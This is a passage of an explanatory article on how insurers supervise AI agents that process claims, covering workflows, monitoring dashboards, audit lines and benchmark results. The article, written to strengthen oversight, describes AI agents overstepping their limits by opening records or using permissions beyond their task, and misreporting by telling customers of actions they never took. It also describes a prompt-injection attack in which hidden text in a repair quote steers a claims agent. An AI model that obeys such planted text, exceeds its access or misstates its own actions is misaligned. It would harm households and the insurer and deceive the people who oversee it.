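# Supervising AI agents at work in business operations such as claims processing

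## Claims work, the agents that do it and the people who supervise them

Claims processing is the work an insurer does between a customer's report of a loss and the final payment or refusal. Claims handlers check that the policy was in force, establish what happened, decide whether the policy covers it, work out how much to pay and look for signs of fraud. Some insurers now give parts of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a claims database or a payment system. Supervising an agent means knowing which of its decisions to trust, having people make the rest, and finding out how often the agent and the people get them wrong.

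AI agents appeal to insurers partly because claims arrive in bursts. Libatique (2026), in *IAG bets on agentic AI where conduct risk is highest*, reports 264,000 claims from extreme weather in Australia in 2025, half of them from Ex-Tropical Cyclone Alfred. No insurer keeps enough handlers on staff all year for a surge like that, so small claims wait while people deal with the large ones.

### One household claim, step by step

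iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* reports an example that Kranthi Nekkalapu, an AI executive at the Australian insurer Suncorp, gave at a conference in June 2026. A storm brings a tree down on a retaining wall. The impact damages a pipe beside the wall, and water seeps into the garage and ruins the carpets and rugs there. The household claims on its contents insurance.

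The claim begins when the customer reports the damage by phone or app, which insurers call the first notice of loss. An agent can hold this conversation, ask for missing details, sort the claim by type and send it to the right queue. Suncorp's voice agents take the first report of some claims and hand over to a person when a claim gets complicated. At Lemonade, a US insurer that sells its policies online, a bot named AI Jim takes 96% of first notices, according to the company's annual report for 2025. Mistakes at this stage are easy to make and expensive later. If the agent records "burst pipe" but leaves out the tree that fell in the storm, every later step starts from the wrong event. The customer has to explain again, or never learns that the file is wrong. The insurer sends the claim to the wrong team, and perhaps sends an assessor after the garage has already dried out.

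The agent then checks coverage by looking up the policy, confirming that it was in force on the night of the storm and retrieving the clauses on garages, floor coverings and water. Policies differ on whether a fitted carpet counts as contents or as part of the building, so an agent that reads last year's wording or misses an optional extra can refuse a household coverage it has paid for. It can also approve a loss that the policy doesn't cover, in which case the insurer pays for a risk it never priced. Either mistake will probably recur on every claim under the same wording.

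The hard part of this claim is determining the cause of loss. Nekkalapu said it could be the storm, the leaking water or the impact of the tree, and coverage depends on which. Many policies list these as separate insured events, each with its own conditions and exclusions. An agent can compare the customer's account with photographs and weather records and propose a cause. Suncorp is building agents to do this. Nekkalapu put their accuracy at 99 percent, a company figure that he gave without describing the test behind it. A wrong answer usually affects the whole claim, so a household with a covered loss gets nothing, or an insurer pays in full for damage that the policy excludes.

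Working out the amount involves a lot of arithmetic. The agent reads receipts and repair quotes, applies the policy limit and subtracts the excess, which is the part of each loss that the customer bears. It also takes judgement, for example to decide whether a wet rug needs cleaning or replacing. Green (2026) notes in *Claims AI's safest first win*, citing the association of US insurance regulators, that insurers already use AI to estimate damage from photographs and past data. An overpayment comes out of the insurer's funds. Underpayment is harder to notice, because a customer who receives a plausible sum has little reason to redo the calculation.

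To check for fraud, an agent can compare the claim with earlier ones and look for inconsistencies between documents. This work is getting harder. Green describes a report from the British insurer Aviva that a growing number of claims rely on AI-generated images and manipulated documents. Missing a fraud costs the insurer the payment and may encourage another attempt. A false alarm puts an honest household under suspicion and delays its money at a bad time.

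Then the insurer pays or declines. An agent with access to the payment system can pay a claim in seconds, and money sent to the wrong account may be hard to recover. A wrongful denial leaves the household to pay for its own repairs and exposes the insurer to complaints, regulatory action and lawsuits. Lemonade's list of principal business risks includes both algorithms that overpay claims and denials or late payments that damage the business.

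A customer who disagrees with a decision can appeal, first to the insurer and then, depending on the country, to an ombudsman or a court. An agent can assemble the file for the appeal but is a poor choice to decide it, because the same system reading the same record will tend to reach the same answer, and the customer loses the second look that an appeal is meant to provide. Appeals also give the insurer one-sided information about its errors, since people who were paid too much do not appeal and many who were paid too little do not know it.

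### What makes the system an agent, and what a trace contains

Insurers automated parts of claims handling long before they had AI agents. A fixed-rule system applies conditions that somebody wrote in advance. For example, it might pay a claim if the policy is active, the sum is below a limit and the weather service recorded a storm at that postcode. It treats identical inputs identically, and a handler can read the rule. A predictive model only returns one output for a claim, such as a fraud score of 0.83, and a person or a rule then decides what to do about it.

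An agent chooses each step based on what the last one found. On the garage claim, it might find a storm in the weather records, notice the pipe in the photographs, go back to the policy for the clause on escaping water, and ask the customer when the leak began. Another claim of the same type could take different steps. This flexibility lets an agent handle claims that nobody wrote a rule for. It also gives a supervisor more to check, because an agent can choose the wrong steps as well as reach the wrong conclusion, and because it acts on its mistakes by sending the letter or making the payment.

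In practice, the boundary between agents and older automation is blurry. Suncorp maps the whole claims process as a fixed workflow and lets agents carry out individual tasks within it, so agents don't determine the order of the main stages. The German pet insurance process described in Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* is closer to the older kind of automation. Software extracts the text of a vet's invoice, AI models validate fields such as the date and policy number and compare them with the policy data, and human experts handle uncertain cases. Allianz processed 49.7% of these claims fully automatically in 2025. Figures like this measure automation in general, and agents do only some of that work.

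The basic material for checking an agent's work is the trace, the stored record of its steps, tool calls and retrieved documents on one case. A trace of the garage claim would contain the customer's report as the agent received it, the policy clauses it retrieved, its query to the weather service and the reply, the photographs it opened, the amount it calculated, and the point at which it paid the claim or handed it to a person. A well-kept trace also includes the time of each step and the version of the model that took it.

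Suncorp sends the traces from its agents in real time to one central platform and builds different views of them for different staff. Engineers want to see nearly everything, Nekkalapu said, while business users want to know why the agent made a certain decision on a claim. The two groups look for different failures, so the claims unit and a central technical team divide the work. A trace can be complete and free of technical errors even when the decision is wrong. For example, if the agent never asked whether a pipe had been leaking before the storm, the trace would show no error, so somebody has to know that the question was needed.

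### Two deployments in the insurers' own words

Project Nemo is among the best-documented cases. Allianz launched it in Australia in July 2025 to handle only claims for food that spoils when severe weather cuts a household's power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives a threshold of AUD 500 and describes a claim by an imaginary customer, Laura in Adelaide, who loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage.

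Seven agents handle Laura's food spoilage claim. A planner starts the workflow and a cyber agent monitors data security. The coverage agent verifies that her policy includes food spoilage, the weather agent looks for an event that matches her claim, the fraud agent checks for suspicious signs, and the payout agent determines the amount. The audit agent then reviews the process and summarizes the other agents' decisions. A person reads the summary and decides on the payment less than five minutes after Laura filed. Allianz reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time.

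In this account, Allianz says, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." Its later description, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, that staff are trained to challenge the AI's recommendations, and that dashboards compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes. It does not repeat that a person decides every payment. The two texts are compatible, but the difference matters for supervision. If a person approves all payments, someone at least glances at every claim, but if people see only the likely rejections, the agents approve the rest without human review.

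Lemonade's arrangement is much less restricted. AI Jim handles claims across the company's products, and by the end of 2025 roughly 55% of all claims went through automatically from start to finish, with the system making the final decision. According to the annual report, AI Jim passes on claims it is "not authorized to settle" and those where it identifies concerns, choosing a human expert for each by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. The report mentions no single limit on claim value.

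Both accounts are good evidence of how the work is organised but weak evidence of how well it goes, because they come from companies with an interest in looking fast and careful, and neither includes an error rate.

### How far insurers let agents decide

Most insurers were behind Lemonade in 2026. EIOPA (2026), the EU authority for insurance and pensions, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Only 84 of the 957 uses involved agents, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). These were mainly in early development, and wider adoption in claims was expected in three to five years. In the United States, Decerto's *AI Claims Decisioning Framework 2026* found that 17 of 20 claims leaders still made meaningful claims decisions by hand or with software that only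 routed and tracked the work. Decerto sells software to insurers and its sample is tiny, so the finding is an indication at best.

Some in the industry think that agents should only prepare claims for a person to decide. Rob Galbraith, a consultant whom Green interviewed, wants AI to gather policy terms, loss history, photographs and estimates into one file and leave the decision to the adjuster, the American term for a claims handler. He is particularly firm that a person should be involved before the insurer denies a claim.

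Insurers that let software decide claims mostly limit it to approvals. Suncorp wants mandatory human review of claims that an agent would reject, and Allianz similarly escalates potential rejections in Australia. Decerto describes this as the general pattern in the US, where approvals can be automated end to end but denials, reductions and suspected frauds go to a person, which it attributes to regulation. The rule protects customers against the worst single mistake, a wrongly rejected claim. It does less to prevent underpayment, unless reductions also go to a person as Decerto describes, and it does not address overpayment.

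Insurers plan to use more agents. S&P Global's *Australia's general insurers scale up AI as regulators urge risk management* (2026) reports that QBE, another large Australian insurer, plans to at least double the number of agents it has in production in underwriting and claims. Its competitor IAG is working with OpenAI on customer-facing voice agents for storm and other natural disaster claims, which Libatique says are due in the first half of the 2027 financial year.

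### Supervisors, reviewers and an illustrative insurer

These arrangements create two jobs in the claims unit. A reviewer is a claims handler who decides whether to pay the individual claims that the agent passes to a person. Lemonade's human experts do this, and so does whoever reads the audit agent's summary at Allianz. A supervisor is responsible for how well the agent does the unit's work as a whole. The supervisor has to check whether the agent generally handles garage floods correctly, whether the right claims reach the reviewers, and whether the reviewers catch what they should. In a small unit one person may do both jobs, but a supervisor who sees only the claims sent for review misses those the agent settled alone.

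An invented insurer, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, receives 10,000 household claims a month. If its agent decided all of them, it would get 88% right by the insurer's written definition of a correct decision. The insurer therefore lets the agent settle 7,000 claims without review and has it pass the other 3,000 to reviewers. The first group are called accepted claims. Passing a claim to a reviewer is called escalation, so the escalation rate is 30%. This example assumes that the insurer selects the 3,000 better than chance; how to select them is a separate problem.

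| Illustrative insurer, one month | Claims | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims, settled by the agent | 7,000 | 6,720 (96%) | 280 |
| Escalated claims, decided by reviewers | 3,000 | 2,760 (92%) | 240 |
| Agent and reviewers together | 10,000 | 9,480 (94.8%) | 520 |
| Agent alone on every claim, for comparison | 10,000 | 8,800 (88%) | 1,200 |

The 94.8% is the combined reliability, the share of all claims that the agent and the reviewers between them decide correctly. Escalation reduces wrong decisions from 1,200 to 520 a month.

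The reviewers handle harder claims than the agent does, so the first two rows don't show that the agent is better at the work. Of the 8,800 claims that the agent would get right alone, 6,720 are among the accepted claims and the other 2,080 are among the 3,000 it escalates. The agent would therefore get only about 69% of the escalated claims right, compared with 92% for the reviewers.

More than half of the remaining mistakes, 280 of the 520, are in accepted claims, which no reviewer has checked. The example supplies that number, but a real supervisor would see only 7,000 settled claims and a few complaints, and wouldn't know how many of the claims were wrong or which ones.

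## What the claims unit supervises and what a central team monitors

Once an insurer runs agents in several departments, two groups oversee them. In the claims unit, the supervisor checks whether the agent's decisions, amounts, letters and timing are right. A technology, security or risk team handles central monitoring, which tracks uptime, cost, tool failures, access rights and security events for all the company's agents.

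| | Supervisor in the claims unit | Central monitoring team |
|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Did the household get the right decision, the right amount and a correct letter, on time? | Are the company's agents running, affordable, secure and within their permissions? |
| Data | Claim files, policy wordings, letters, complaints, appeals, reviewers' decisions | Logs of sessions and tool calls, running time, cost, permissions, a register of all agents |
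| Alarms | A run of refusals under one clause, a payment far from the repair quote, a rise in complaints | An outage, failed tool calls, a jump in cost, unusual data access, an attempted attack |
| Powers | Send more claims to reviewers, narrow what the agent may settle, have claims decided again | Block or delete an agent, withdraw a tool or a permission, assign an owner |
| Blind spots | Hidden attacks, excessive access, faults that are spread thinly over several units | Wrong decisions that cause no technical error, outdated wording, misleading letters |

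The claims unit and the central team each catch most of what the other misses, but neither will notice a mistake in an accepted claim that nobody reads again.

*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) explains that the usual technical tools track processor use, memory, network delay and the share of successful calls. None of these depends on what the agent's text means, so adding more measures of the same kind doesn't help to check the text. Reading the logs one by one would help, but nobody can do that for tens of thousands of interactions a day. Even at the invented insurer, reading the logs for 7,000 accepted claims a month at ten minutes each would take almost 1,170 hours. Because that is full-time work for seven or eight people, the supervisor has to choose which logs to read.

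### What the makers' dashboards show

Agent 365, which Microsoft made generally available in May 2026, is a typical central monitoring product. Its overview page shows administrators the number of agents in the company's catalogue and, for the past 30 days, the number of people who used an agent, the number of sessions and the total running time. The page also lists agents that have no owner. Pozin and Baroudi (2026) write in *What's New in Agent 365* that administrators can block or delete an agent, give it a new owner and decide which tools agents may use. A map shows them which agents are connected to each other, and another page helps them find unapproved agents on employees' computers.

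The "exception rate" on the overview page is confusingly named. Microsoft defines it as the percentage of sessions that "completed without errors", so a high rate is good, but Pozin and Baroudi use "exceptions" to mean errors. A claims supervisor who sees a rate of 97% should check which meaning applies before reacting. Even if 97% of sessions completed without errors, that is weak evidence that the agent's decisions were correct. A session counts as a success if the agent finished its task, so a session in which it wrongly refused a claim would presumably count.

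*Exploring Super Intelligence Control Tower* (2026), from the workflow software company ServiceNow, describes an engine that automatically scores AI interactions for quality and safety. A central "AI steward" reviews the scores, investigates low-scoring sessions and works with the agent's owner to adjust the agent's configuration, prompts or tools. The owner can also see the scores. These scores are closer to what a supervisor needs than uptime is, but their value in claims depends on the information the scorer has. A scorer with only the trace can check that a refusal letter agrees with the clause the agent retrieved, but not whether that clause was the right one for the household.

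Some products are starting to serve the business units. Microsoft's *Copilot Analytics* (2026), a roadmap entry from July, describes a dashboard in development that will show managers the activity of registered agents. Salesforce, which sells the agent platform Agentforce, runs its own agent on its customer help site. It sorts the measures for that agent into adoption, such as how many visitors start a conversation, and effectiveness. This resembles a supervisor's view because it starts from the work of one unit. Adoption matters less in claims, though, because people with a loss will make a claim whether or not they like the agent.

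The invented insurer's supervisor would want a different screen from any of these, one that shows refusals by policy clause, payments compared with repair quotes, complaints by cause, waiting time by claim type, and reviewers' changes to the agent's proposals. Most of that data is in the claims system, outside the agent platform.

### The supervisor's day, week and month

On an ordinary morning, the supervisor checks the claims waiting for a reviewer, the new complaints, and the previous day's refusals and unusually large payments. The most serious problems come first, so a family without a usable kitchen takes priority over a misspelt street name. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which deals with regulated industries, warns that analysts who don't sort problems by severity spend as much effort on trivial anomalies as on critical ones. If a storm is on the way,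 the supervisor also decides whether to send more claims to reviewers until it is clear how the agent copes.

Once a week, the supervisor reads several complete claims as the customer experienced them, starting with the letter and opening the trace only afterwards. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) offers some evidence that this works. It describes a single agent system in daily use, whose 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks passed throughout most of the incidents studied. The most productive way to find these failures was to have a person look at the product as a user would. The operators made this a weekly 30-minute session in which nobody may write code, and it kept finding more than the automated checks did. The study covers only one system, and its comparison somewhat understates the value of the tests because it selected failures they had missed, but the weekly session takes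 little time.

The weekly work also includes talking with the reviewers about their overrides, which are their changes to the agent's proposals. It also includes checking for upcoming changes, such as new policy wordings, repair price lists or suppliers, that can make a previously correct agent wrong.

Each month, an expert re-decides a random sample of claims so that the supervisor can estimate how often the agent is wrong and then reconsider which claims it may settle. An average is a poor guide for that decision because, as *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* points out, frequent and easy cases dominate it. Suppose the invented insurer's 7,000 accepted claims include 35 for musical instruments. The agent could get all 35 wrong and lower its overall score by only half a percentage point.

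The supervisor's job overlaps with a role that business writers have begun to promote. *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Srinivasan and Wei, 2026) proposes a leader who is responsible for how agents learn, collaborate, perform and work safely alongside people, and compares this role to the product manager's, which emerged with the software industry. Srinivasan is at Harvard Business School and Wei works for Salesforce, according to Beam AI's *What Is an Agent Manager*. Salesforce sells agents, and it benefits if customers come to think of them as staff who need a good manager. Srinivasan and Wei also draw some of their examples from Salesforce.

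The underlying problem is still real. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight*, a press account of the article, describes an accountability gap in which it may be unclear whether the developer, the business unit, the IT department or the risk team is responsible for an agent's flawed decision. In October 2026, Singapore's central bank issued guidelines that call for clear accountability for AI risk at all financial institutions, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The guidelines cover AI agents, and their oversight requirements take effect in October 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

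PYMNTS lists four duties for an agent manager: setting measures tied to business results, monitoring outputs for bias and accuracy, auditing decisions against policy, and overseeing retraining when performance slips. A central team could probably handle retraining, but it would struggle to audit claims decisions because deciding whether a refusal was correct often takes professional judgement. An insurer that appoints an agent manager in its technology department therefore still needs a supervisor in claims.

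PYMNTS reports the article's advice to supervise agents as if they were employees, but that comparison may make people less careful. *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) cites research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, who found that people caught 18% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. Supervisors also need time for the role, and Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* recommends writing the oversight of agents into managers' job descriptions, with time and authority to do it. Gartner sells advice on such matters, but without that time a team leader with a full caseload would probably not get through the weekly reading.

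### A water-damage fault from both sides

Suppose the invented insurer changes its household policy. The old wording covers water that escapes suddenly, for example from a burst pipe, and excludes slow leaks. The new wording, for policies that start or renew from 1 July, also covers slow leaks that the household couldn't reasonably have noticed. Other policies stay on the old wording until they renew, so the insurer keeps both versions in the document store that its agent searches. But the agent's search tool keeps returning the old wording for every policy, including those on the new wording.

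A customer renews her policy on 3 July. In August she finds that a leak behind the dishwasher has rotted the kitchen floor. The agent confirms that the policy is in force, searches for the clause on slow leaks, retrieves the old exclusion and declines the claim. This insurer, unlike Suncorp or Allianz, lets its agent decline small claims without review. The customer receives a polite letter that quotes the exclusion accurately, even though her claim was valid.

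The central team sees nothing unusual. The search tool responded in the usual time and returned a genuine company document. The agent stayed within its permissions, the session ended without an error and the cost was normal. The average running time may have fallen slightly, because a refusal takes fewer steps than a payment. An automatic quality score would probably be high, since the letter is clear and agrees with the clause in the trace.

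The supervisor knows that the policy wording became more generous in July, so refusals for slow leaks should be falling as policies renew, but they aren't. The supervisor opens three refusal letters, compares the clause in each with the customer's own policy, and finds that two of the customers were on the new wording. This check takes perhaps fifteen minutes. Finding the problem could take months if whoever rewrote the policy never told the claims unit, or if the supervisor watches only the total number of refusals, where a few slow-leak cases are too small a share to notice.

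Sending all refusals to a person would not reliably catch this error, because the reviewer would open a file that the agent had prepared, containing the old clause and a sensible argument from it. A reviewer who relied on that file would confirm the refusal. Only one who remembered that the clause had changed, or who looked up the customer's policy independently, would stop it.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found that 53% of the verifiable public incidents it studied were silent. It notes that an AI system can pass the standard checks on error rate, response time and availability while returning outdated documents. Public incidents are not a random sample, so the figure can't be used to estimate the share at any one insurer. Silent faults seem more likely than noisy ones to be missing from the sample, because somebody has to discover them first.

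A check that compares the version of the wording the agent retrieved with the version on the customer's policy record would catch this fault. Monitoring the age of retrieved documents, one of the remedies in *Evaluation Blindness*, would not, because the old wording is still correct for every customer who hasn't renewed. Engineers can build the check easily, and the central team can run it on every claim from then on, but somebody in claims has to tell them that two versions are in force at once.

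### Faults that only a central team can see

Other faults are invisible to the claims unit. In a prompt-injection attack, somebody hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow it. Techzine describes a ServiceNow demonstration in which the software intercepted an instruction telling a pricing agent to set a shipping price to one dollar. A claimant could put similar text into a repair quote, in white letters on a white page. The result might look to a supervisor like any other approved claim, with a payment that matches the quote. A security team can search the input of every agent in the company for the same hidden text.

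An agent can also decide every claim correctly while opening medical or staff records it has no reason to see. This shows up in access logs but not in claims files. Pozin and Baroudi give the related example of agents whose tools run with the login of the employee who built them, which may give an agent far more power than anyone intended. Such faults are urgent and can be recognised without insurance knowledge, so it makes sense for the central team to act on them without asking the claims unit first. According to APMdigest, ServiceNow's product can shut down an agent in real time when it exceeds its permissions.

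A central team can also catch faults that are spread too thinly for any one unit to notice. If the supplier of the underlying model changes it, the agents for household, motor and travel claims may each begin to make a few odd decisions a week. Each supervisor sees only mistakes that seem unrelated, but a team that receives reports from all three can see that they began on the same day.

Some problems take both groups to diagnose. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a system that, under time pressure, began to produce more generic and occasionally wrong outputs because key information was missing. Response times, error rates and volumes all stayed within their limits. Somebody found the fault only by matching slow periods in one monitoring system with poor results in another. Something similar could happen after a storm if photographs load slowly and the agent goes ahead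 without them. The central team would have a record of the delay and the claims unit would have many strange repair estimates, and they would probably need to compare the two to find the cause.

The groups therefore have to send each other specific information. If the document search fails for two hours, the central team should give the supervisor the numbers of the claims the agent decided during that time. If it only reports that service is back to normal, the supervisor has to guess which households the failure affected. When the supervisor finds wrong decisions, he or she sends the central team the claim numbers, the decision the agent made, the decision it should have made and the correct clause. For the water-damage fault, the central team can then start from the supervisor's two bad letters, search the traces for every claim in which the agent retrieved the old exclusion, and compare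 those claims with the renewal dates. This produces the complete list of affected claims that the insurer needs before it can correct them.

ServiceNow's product has a channel for this, since owners can open cases as well as respond to them. It is harder to agree beforehand who may pause the agent late at night, and on what evidence. Gartner advises heads of human resources to set such intervention points with IT and business leaders, for example a confidence level below which a person must step in. But that threshold wouldn't have stopped the water-damage refusals if the agent was confident in the clause it had found. The supervisor also needs the right to request a pause based on a few bad letters, even when every technical measure is normal.

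### Who checks the supervisor

Financial companies have long divided risk control into three lines of defence. Britain's financial regulator noted in 2003 that many firms already did this, according to *The Three Lines in 2026*, a commentary by Protecht, which sells risk software. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) popularised the model from 2013 and later dropped "defence" from its name. It issued the current version in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*.

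*The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises the three roles. The first line is the managers and operating staff who own and manage risk in their daily work. The second line is the risk specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance and makes no management decisions. At the invented insurer, the supervisor and reviewers are in the first line, the risk and compliance teams are in the second, and the auditors, who report to the board, are in the third.

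Central monitoring can span the first and second lines. Engineers who run the agent platform do operational work, which arguably puts them in the first line with the claims unit, while a risk team that challenges both groups is in the second. GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* criticises the 2026 revision for leaving the place of information security and quality assurance unclear, since many such teams both operate and advise. A central team isn't necessarily independent, because the engineers who built the claims agent have as much reason as the claims unit to hope that it performs well.

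A claims unit that management judges on cost and speed has reasons not to look too hard for its agent's mistakes. If a reviewer at the invented insurer needs 30 minutes per claim, letting the agent settle another 500 claims a month saves 250 hours of work. That saving is immediate and visible, while the additional wrong decisions appear later or never, and a wrongful refusal saves the insurer money at first. These incentives can distort the results without anyone cheating. The supervisor may draw the monthly sample from simple claims because they are quicker to check, or count a doubtful refusal as a reasonable judgement call.

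Giving daily supervision to the central team or the risk department would mostly move the problem. Whoever decides each day what the agent may settle becomes responsible for the results, and someone else then has to check that person. The IIA applied this reasoning to auditors in the version of its model that it replaced in 2026, which said they protect their independence by staying out of management decisions and by declining to give assurance on work they are, or recently were, responsible for. The same text described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management". Moving supervision would also take it away from the people most likely to know that the water-damage wording had changed.

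It seems better to leave daily supervision in the unit and add outside checks where the unit could make its own results look better than they are. At the invented insurer, people outside the unit could do these checks without running the agent. The risk team could draw the monthly sample, and a claims expert whose bonus doesn't depend on the unit's costs could decide those claims again without seeing the agent's answer. The risk team would receive the results of this review on the same day as the supervisor, and would have to approve any change to the written definition of a correct decision. Internal audit would test once a year whether all this had happened.

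These checks have drawbacks. Finextra describes how some companies place the checkers inside the business unit, in a group called "1b" beside the "1a" managers who own the controls. FMSB's *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for financial markets, warns that splitting the first line can dilute or fragment responsibility and duplicate work. A supervisor who knows that another group will check the claims may read fewer of them.

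Outside checks also depend on cooperation between departments, which is often weak. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals. Only 9% reported a mature effort to coordinate such checks across their organisation, and 60% said theirs had not started or was at an early stage. The survey covered risk in general, but there is little reason to expect companies to do better with agents, which are newer. The insurer should at least decide in advance who has the final say when the outside expert calls a refusal wrong and the supervisor defends it. If that person is the manager who answers for the unit's costs, the outside check loses much of its value.

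## Why claims knowledge is needed to recognise a wrong decision

A supervisor and an outside expert who disagree about a refusal need a written definition of a correct decision to settle it, rather than seniority. If each of them judges the agent by personal habit, the monthly error count will depend mostly on who reviewed the decisions. Writing the definition takes a lot of claims knowledge, because the writer has to foresee how a decision can go wrong.

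### A written definition

A useful definition consists of tests that usually give the same result when two handlers apply them separately to the same file. The invented insurer's definition for household claims has seven parts.

| Part | What a correct decision requires |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | The policy was in force on the date that counts, the claimant is entitled to claim, and no failure to disclose facts bars the claim |
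| Cause | The recorded cause is the main cause of the damage, given everything in the file |
| Coverage and exclusions | The agent checked every section that might cover the loss, and any exclusion it relied on applies and has no exception |
| Amount | The payment follows the policy's formula, within a stated tolerance |
| Evidence | The file supports each fact on which the decision depends |
| Explanation | The letter gives the real reason, accurately and clearly enough for the customer to challenge it |
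| Deadline | The customer received the decision within a stated number of days |

The last three parts reflect what regulators expect. The FCA's *ICOBS 8.1 Insurers*, a rule from Britain's financial conduct regulator, requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. The NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), a model law for the states written by the association of US insurance regulators, lists specific unfair practices. These include refusing a claim without a reasonable investigation, taking too long to decide after the investigation, and failing to explain a denial promptly and accurately. An insurer breaks this law only if it acts flagrantly, or so often that the conduct looks like a general business practice. An agent's repeated mistake might therefore meet that test, although one handler's slip rarely would. To count errors,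 the insurer has to replace words like "promptly" with numbers, for example ten working days from the last document.

Eligibility also depends on which date the insurer uses. Household insurers usually apply the policy in force when the damage happened, but a slow leak can start before a renewal and be discovered after it. The invented insurer uses the day the household discovers the damage, so the new wording applied to the customer who renewed on 3 July and found her rotten kitchen floor in August.

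A British handler deciding whether a storm caused damage could start with the three questions in *Storm damage*, guidance from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. Was there a storm around the date of the damage? Is the damage of a kind that storms cause? Was the storm the main cause, or might the damage have happened anyway? The third question is the hardest. If a retaining wall collapses after a storm, for example, the handler needs to know whether it had weep-holes, the small gaps that let water drain from behind it. The Ombudsman doesn't regard the collapse as storm damage if the earth behind the wall became saturated over time. An agent's trace could include the weather record, the photographs and the policy even though the agent never checked for weep-holes. Even if the storm wasn't the main cause, the insurer may still have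 to pay, because another part of the policy may cover the loss, and the Ombudsman expects the insurer to check.

Exclusions need the most careful wording. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of language models on insurance claims from researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University, breaks each exclusion into four true-or-false judgements:

X = e ∧ k ∧ v ∧ ¬z

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The exclusion blocks payment (X is true) only if the excluded condition is present (e), that condition has the required connection to the loss (k), the exclusion is legally and contractually effective (v), and no exception restores coverage (¬z). In the rotten kitchen floor claim, the leak was gradual and caused the damage, so e and k are true. But the new wording's exception for hidden leaks makes z true, so the exclusion does not block payment.

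The old wording has no such exception, but if the invented insurer were British, some of its refusals under that wording would still be wrong. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Gradual damage*, the Ombudsman is likely to tell an insurer to pay despite the exclusion if the customer couldn't reasonably have known about the damage and claimed as soon as they could have. It took the same approach in *DRN 5738485*, a dispute about damp and leaking underground pipes. An automatic check that the agent used the right version of the wording would pass these refusals, and nothing in the policy documents would reveal the mistake.

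The payment on a claim needs a formula that sets the order of the steps, because the order can change the result. For example, a claim might have a loss of 3,000, an excess of 200 and a policy limit of 2,500. Subtracting the excess first leaves 2,800, which the limit reduces to 2,500. Applying the limit first leaves 2,500, and subtracting the excess then leaves 2,300. The arithmetic is correct both times, so only someone who knows which order this policy requires can tell which payment is right.

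Real formulas often have more steps. A medical claim in *InsClaimBench* starts with a bill of 24,000 yuan. The insurer subtracts 2,000 for expenses outside the policy and 10,000 that other compensation already covers, which leaves 12,000. The policy repays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest:

0.5 × 10,000 + 2,000 = 7,000

If only 6,500 remains under the policy limit, the claim is worth 6,500. If the limit is high enough but the insurer has already advanced 1,000, the claim is still worth 7,000, but only 6,000 is now due. A supervisor who compared that payment with the bill, or even with the value of the claim, would think it was too low.

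### Right outcomes reached wrongly

The outcome of a claim is the decision to pay or refuse, together with the amount. An agent can handle a claim badly and still reach the right outcome. For example, it might record the slow leak behind the dishwasher as a burst pipe, which the policy also covers, and pay the correct sum. The invented insurer includes only wrong outcomes in its error rate, so all 280 wrong decisions among its 7,000 accepted claims are wrong outcomes. It separately counts claims where the agent made a mistake but reached the right outcome. These usually leave the insurer with little to put right for the customer, but the same mistake may prevent the next household from being paid.

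Such cases seem to be common. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined how three models handled airline and retail customer service in a widely used benchmark. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained a hidden violation. The exact percentages deserve some caution because GPT-5 graded the runs and was also one of the models tested, although the researchers analysed 131 of the cases by hand.

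Four of their checks carry over easily to claims. The supervisor checks whether what the agent told the customer matches the data it had retrieved, whether it described the policy correctly, whether its actions followed the policy, and whether it did what it told the customer it had done. If the agent writes to the customer that an assessor will call but the trace contains no booking, the claim fails the last check even if the payment is right.

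Insurers made this mistake with human handlers too. When the FCA reviewed business interruption claims, it found that quality checks focused on the financial outcome and missed unreasonable delays, according to Actuarial Post's *FCA publishes review of BI insurance claims handling*.

### How six models decided 3,780 claims

The most detailed evidence on how claims decisions go wrong comes from *InsClaimBench*, which appeared in October 2026. It contains 3,780 synthetic car, property and health insurance claims, grouped into 375 families. Each family has a base claim and variants that change the facts behind one judgement but keep unrelated facts the same. Claims experts, with help from language models, extracted the rules from policy terms, law and professional knowledge. The experts also set out how the rules combine into judgements on eligibility, on event and cause, and on coverage and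 exclusions, and how those judgements lead to a payout decision and an amount. The benchmark contains 86,656 judgements on single rules, about 23 per claim.

| Model | Single rules right | Every rule in the claim right | Payout decision right | Decision and amount right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.48% | 36.90% | 80.05% | 69.72% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 94.58% | 31.96% | 79.29% | 73.15% |
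| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 26.51% | 77.46% | 69.21% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 26.43% | 76.64% | 64.88% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.31% | 14.68% | 80.19% | 64.26% |
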